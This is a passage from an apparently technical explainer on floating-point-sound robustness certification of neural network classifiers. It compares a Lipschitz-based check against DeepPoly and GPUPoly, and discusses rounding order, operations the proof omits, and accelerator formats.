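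| Network | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | Modified GPUPoly, float32 network | GPUPoly run in float32 | Lipschitz check with measurements, float32 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 96.7% | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.4% | 17.5% | 0.02% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5% | 0.7% | 0% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 3.0% | 0.02% | 27.5% |

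The Lipschitz check was also faster. With measurements, it took 5 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the modified GPUPoly on a data-centre GPU. The Lipschitz times exclude computing the spectral norms, which Murray did once per network by error-tracked Gram iteration. Spread over the test set, that computation adds less than 5 milliseconds per image.

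The comparison favours DeepPoly in several ways. DeepPoly verifies a smaller set of perturbations, because it limits the change to each pixel instead of the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation. For MNIST, Murray set the per-pixel limit to 0.3/√784, or about 0.0107, so the set fits inside the ball that the Lipschitz check covers. The modified program also undercounts the rounding in float32 additions, and with all of it counted, its float32 results would be the same or worse.

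But the choice of networks strongly favours the Lipschitz check, because Murray and Tobler and colleagues trained them all with the method of Leino and colleagues, which keeps the global Lipschitz constant small. DeepPoly does much better on networks trained for bounds of its own kind. On one such MNIST network, Müller and colleagues verified 8,809 of 9,703 correctly classified images for changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, a limit 28 times larger. Their verifier also handles convolutional and residual networks with up to a million neurons, while Murray's handles only fully connected ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method a developer should prefer for a network that has yet to be trained.

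Murray knows of a few other verifiers that are sound for floating-point networks, but they work only on small networks. One was tested on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Others translate the network into C code and pass it to a program verifier. These were tested on networks with up to 170,000 parameters, fewer than Murray's smallest image network has.

### Whether the bound holds for every order of addition

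The machine that runs a network may add terms in an order that the certifier doesn't know. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic done in one order can miss the results of other orders, even when it rounds outwards at every step. Their example adds 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in float32. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 2²⁴ + 2 is a float32 number, so nothing is rounded and the interval is the single point 2²⁴ + 2. But a machine that starts with 2²⁴ and adds 1 gets 2²⁴ again, because the sum is halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds down. The same happens when it adds the second 1, so its result is 2²⁴, which is outside the interval.

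Analyzing one particular order, such as largest first, doesn't solve this. Adding 2²⁴, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 in that order gives 2²⁴ + 6, while adding 2²⁴ last gives 2²⁴ + 4, so an analysis that follows the first order can miss the lower result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general.

They also proved that the widening technique ERAN's verifiers rely on can fail. For the sum of nine ones and 2²⁴, the widened interval still misses the result a machine gets by starting with 2²⁴. This casts doubt on Müller and colleagues' claim that GPUPoly covers every order of addition. Murray accepted that claim, so the comparison may make ERAN look better than it is in this respect too.

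The objection doesn't apply to the error bound in the Lipschitz check, because that bound holds for every order of summation, so there is no need to find the worst one. The bound takes the largest number of roundings that a product could pass through and applies them all to the sum of absolute values. For 1, 1 and 2²⁴, it is three unit roundoffs times 2²⁴ + 2, which is about 3. The true sum is 2²⁴ + 2, so the bound allows any result from about 2²⁴ − 1 to 2²⁴ + 5, which includes the computed result of 2²⁴. With nine ones instead of two, the bound is about 10 and the actual error is 9.

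This also works when one machine computes the scores for the certificate and another classifies x′. The bound at x holds for the first machine and the bound over the ball holds for the second, provided that both use the assumed format and rounding. One small reservation is that the version of the proof that Murray checked by computer covers only left-to-right addition, and its extension to other orders relies on a standard textbook result.

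Szász and colleagues argue more broadly that a verifier must account for the machine that runs the network, and they support this with networks built to behave differently in different environments. They think practical verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about that machine. The Lipschitz check does not require knowing the order of operations, but it still assumes that every operation rounds in a standard way.

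### Operations that the proof leaves out

Some departures from standard rounding are easy to include. If a processor rounds in a fixed direction instead of to the nearest number, Murray replaces u with 2u. If it replaces subnormal numbers with zero, as TensorFlow does in float32, each operation can introduce an extra absolute error of up to 2⁻¹²⁶. Even added up over all the operations in a large network, these errors are far too small to affect a typical certificate. Murray derived both extensions by hand but did not check them by computer.

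The proof also requires an activation function that acts on one value at a time and does not round. ReLU and the absolute value qualify, but sigmoid and tanh do not because computers only approximate them. Sorting values in pairs, which many norm-preserving networks use in place of ReLU, does not round, but the current proof excludes it because it acts on two values at once. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalization, which rescales the values between layers, introduce roundings that the proof doesn't cover. Murray expects each of these to add one more term to the bound. Error analyses by Beuzeville and colleagues and by El Arar and colleagues show what the term would look like for activations that round, although both consider a single input at a time and assume no overflow. Convolutions are probably covered already, given a sound bound on their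 spectral norms.

Fused operations and specialised hardware are harder to include. Software often merges several network steps into one routine that rounds at different points, and accelerators may mix formats within a single sum. These details vary between products and are not always public. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that someone else has run a network correctly, handles this variation by combining worst-case IEEE 754 bounds with thresholds taken from measured errors. The measured thresholds are tighter, but they would not support a certificate, because the worst x′ may not be among the inputs measured.

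Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32, which could also make certification easier by removing most of the rounding that makes the float16 bound so large. If the 784-input layer ran this way, with standard rounding, and converted each score back to float16 only at the end, the float32 additions would contribute a relative error of at most about 0.00005 and the final conversion about 0.0005. The required slack would then be about 0.011 instead of 9.5, small enough to certify ordinary images at ε = 0.3. A deeper network would need more slack, and the matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs don't use the standard rounding assumed here. Murray lists this kind of hardware as future work.
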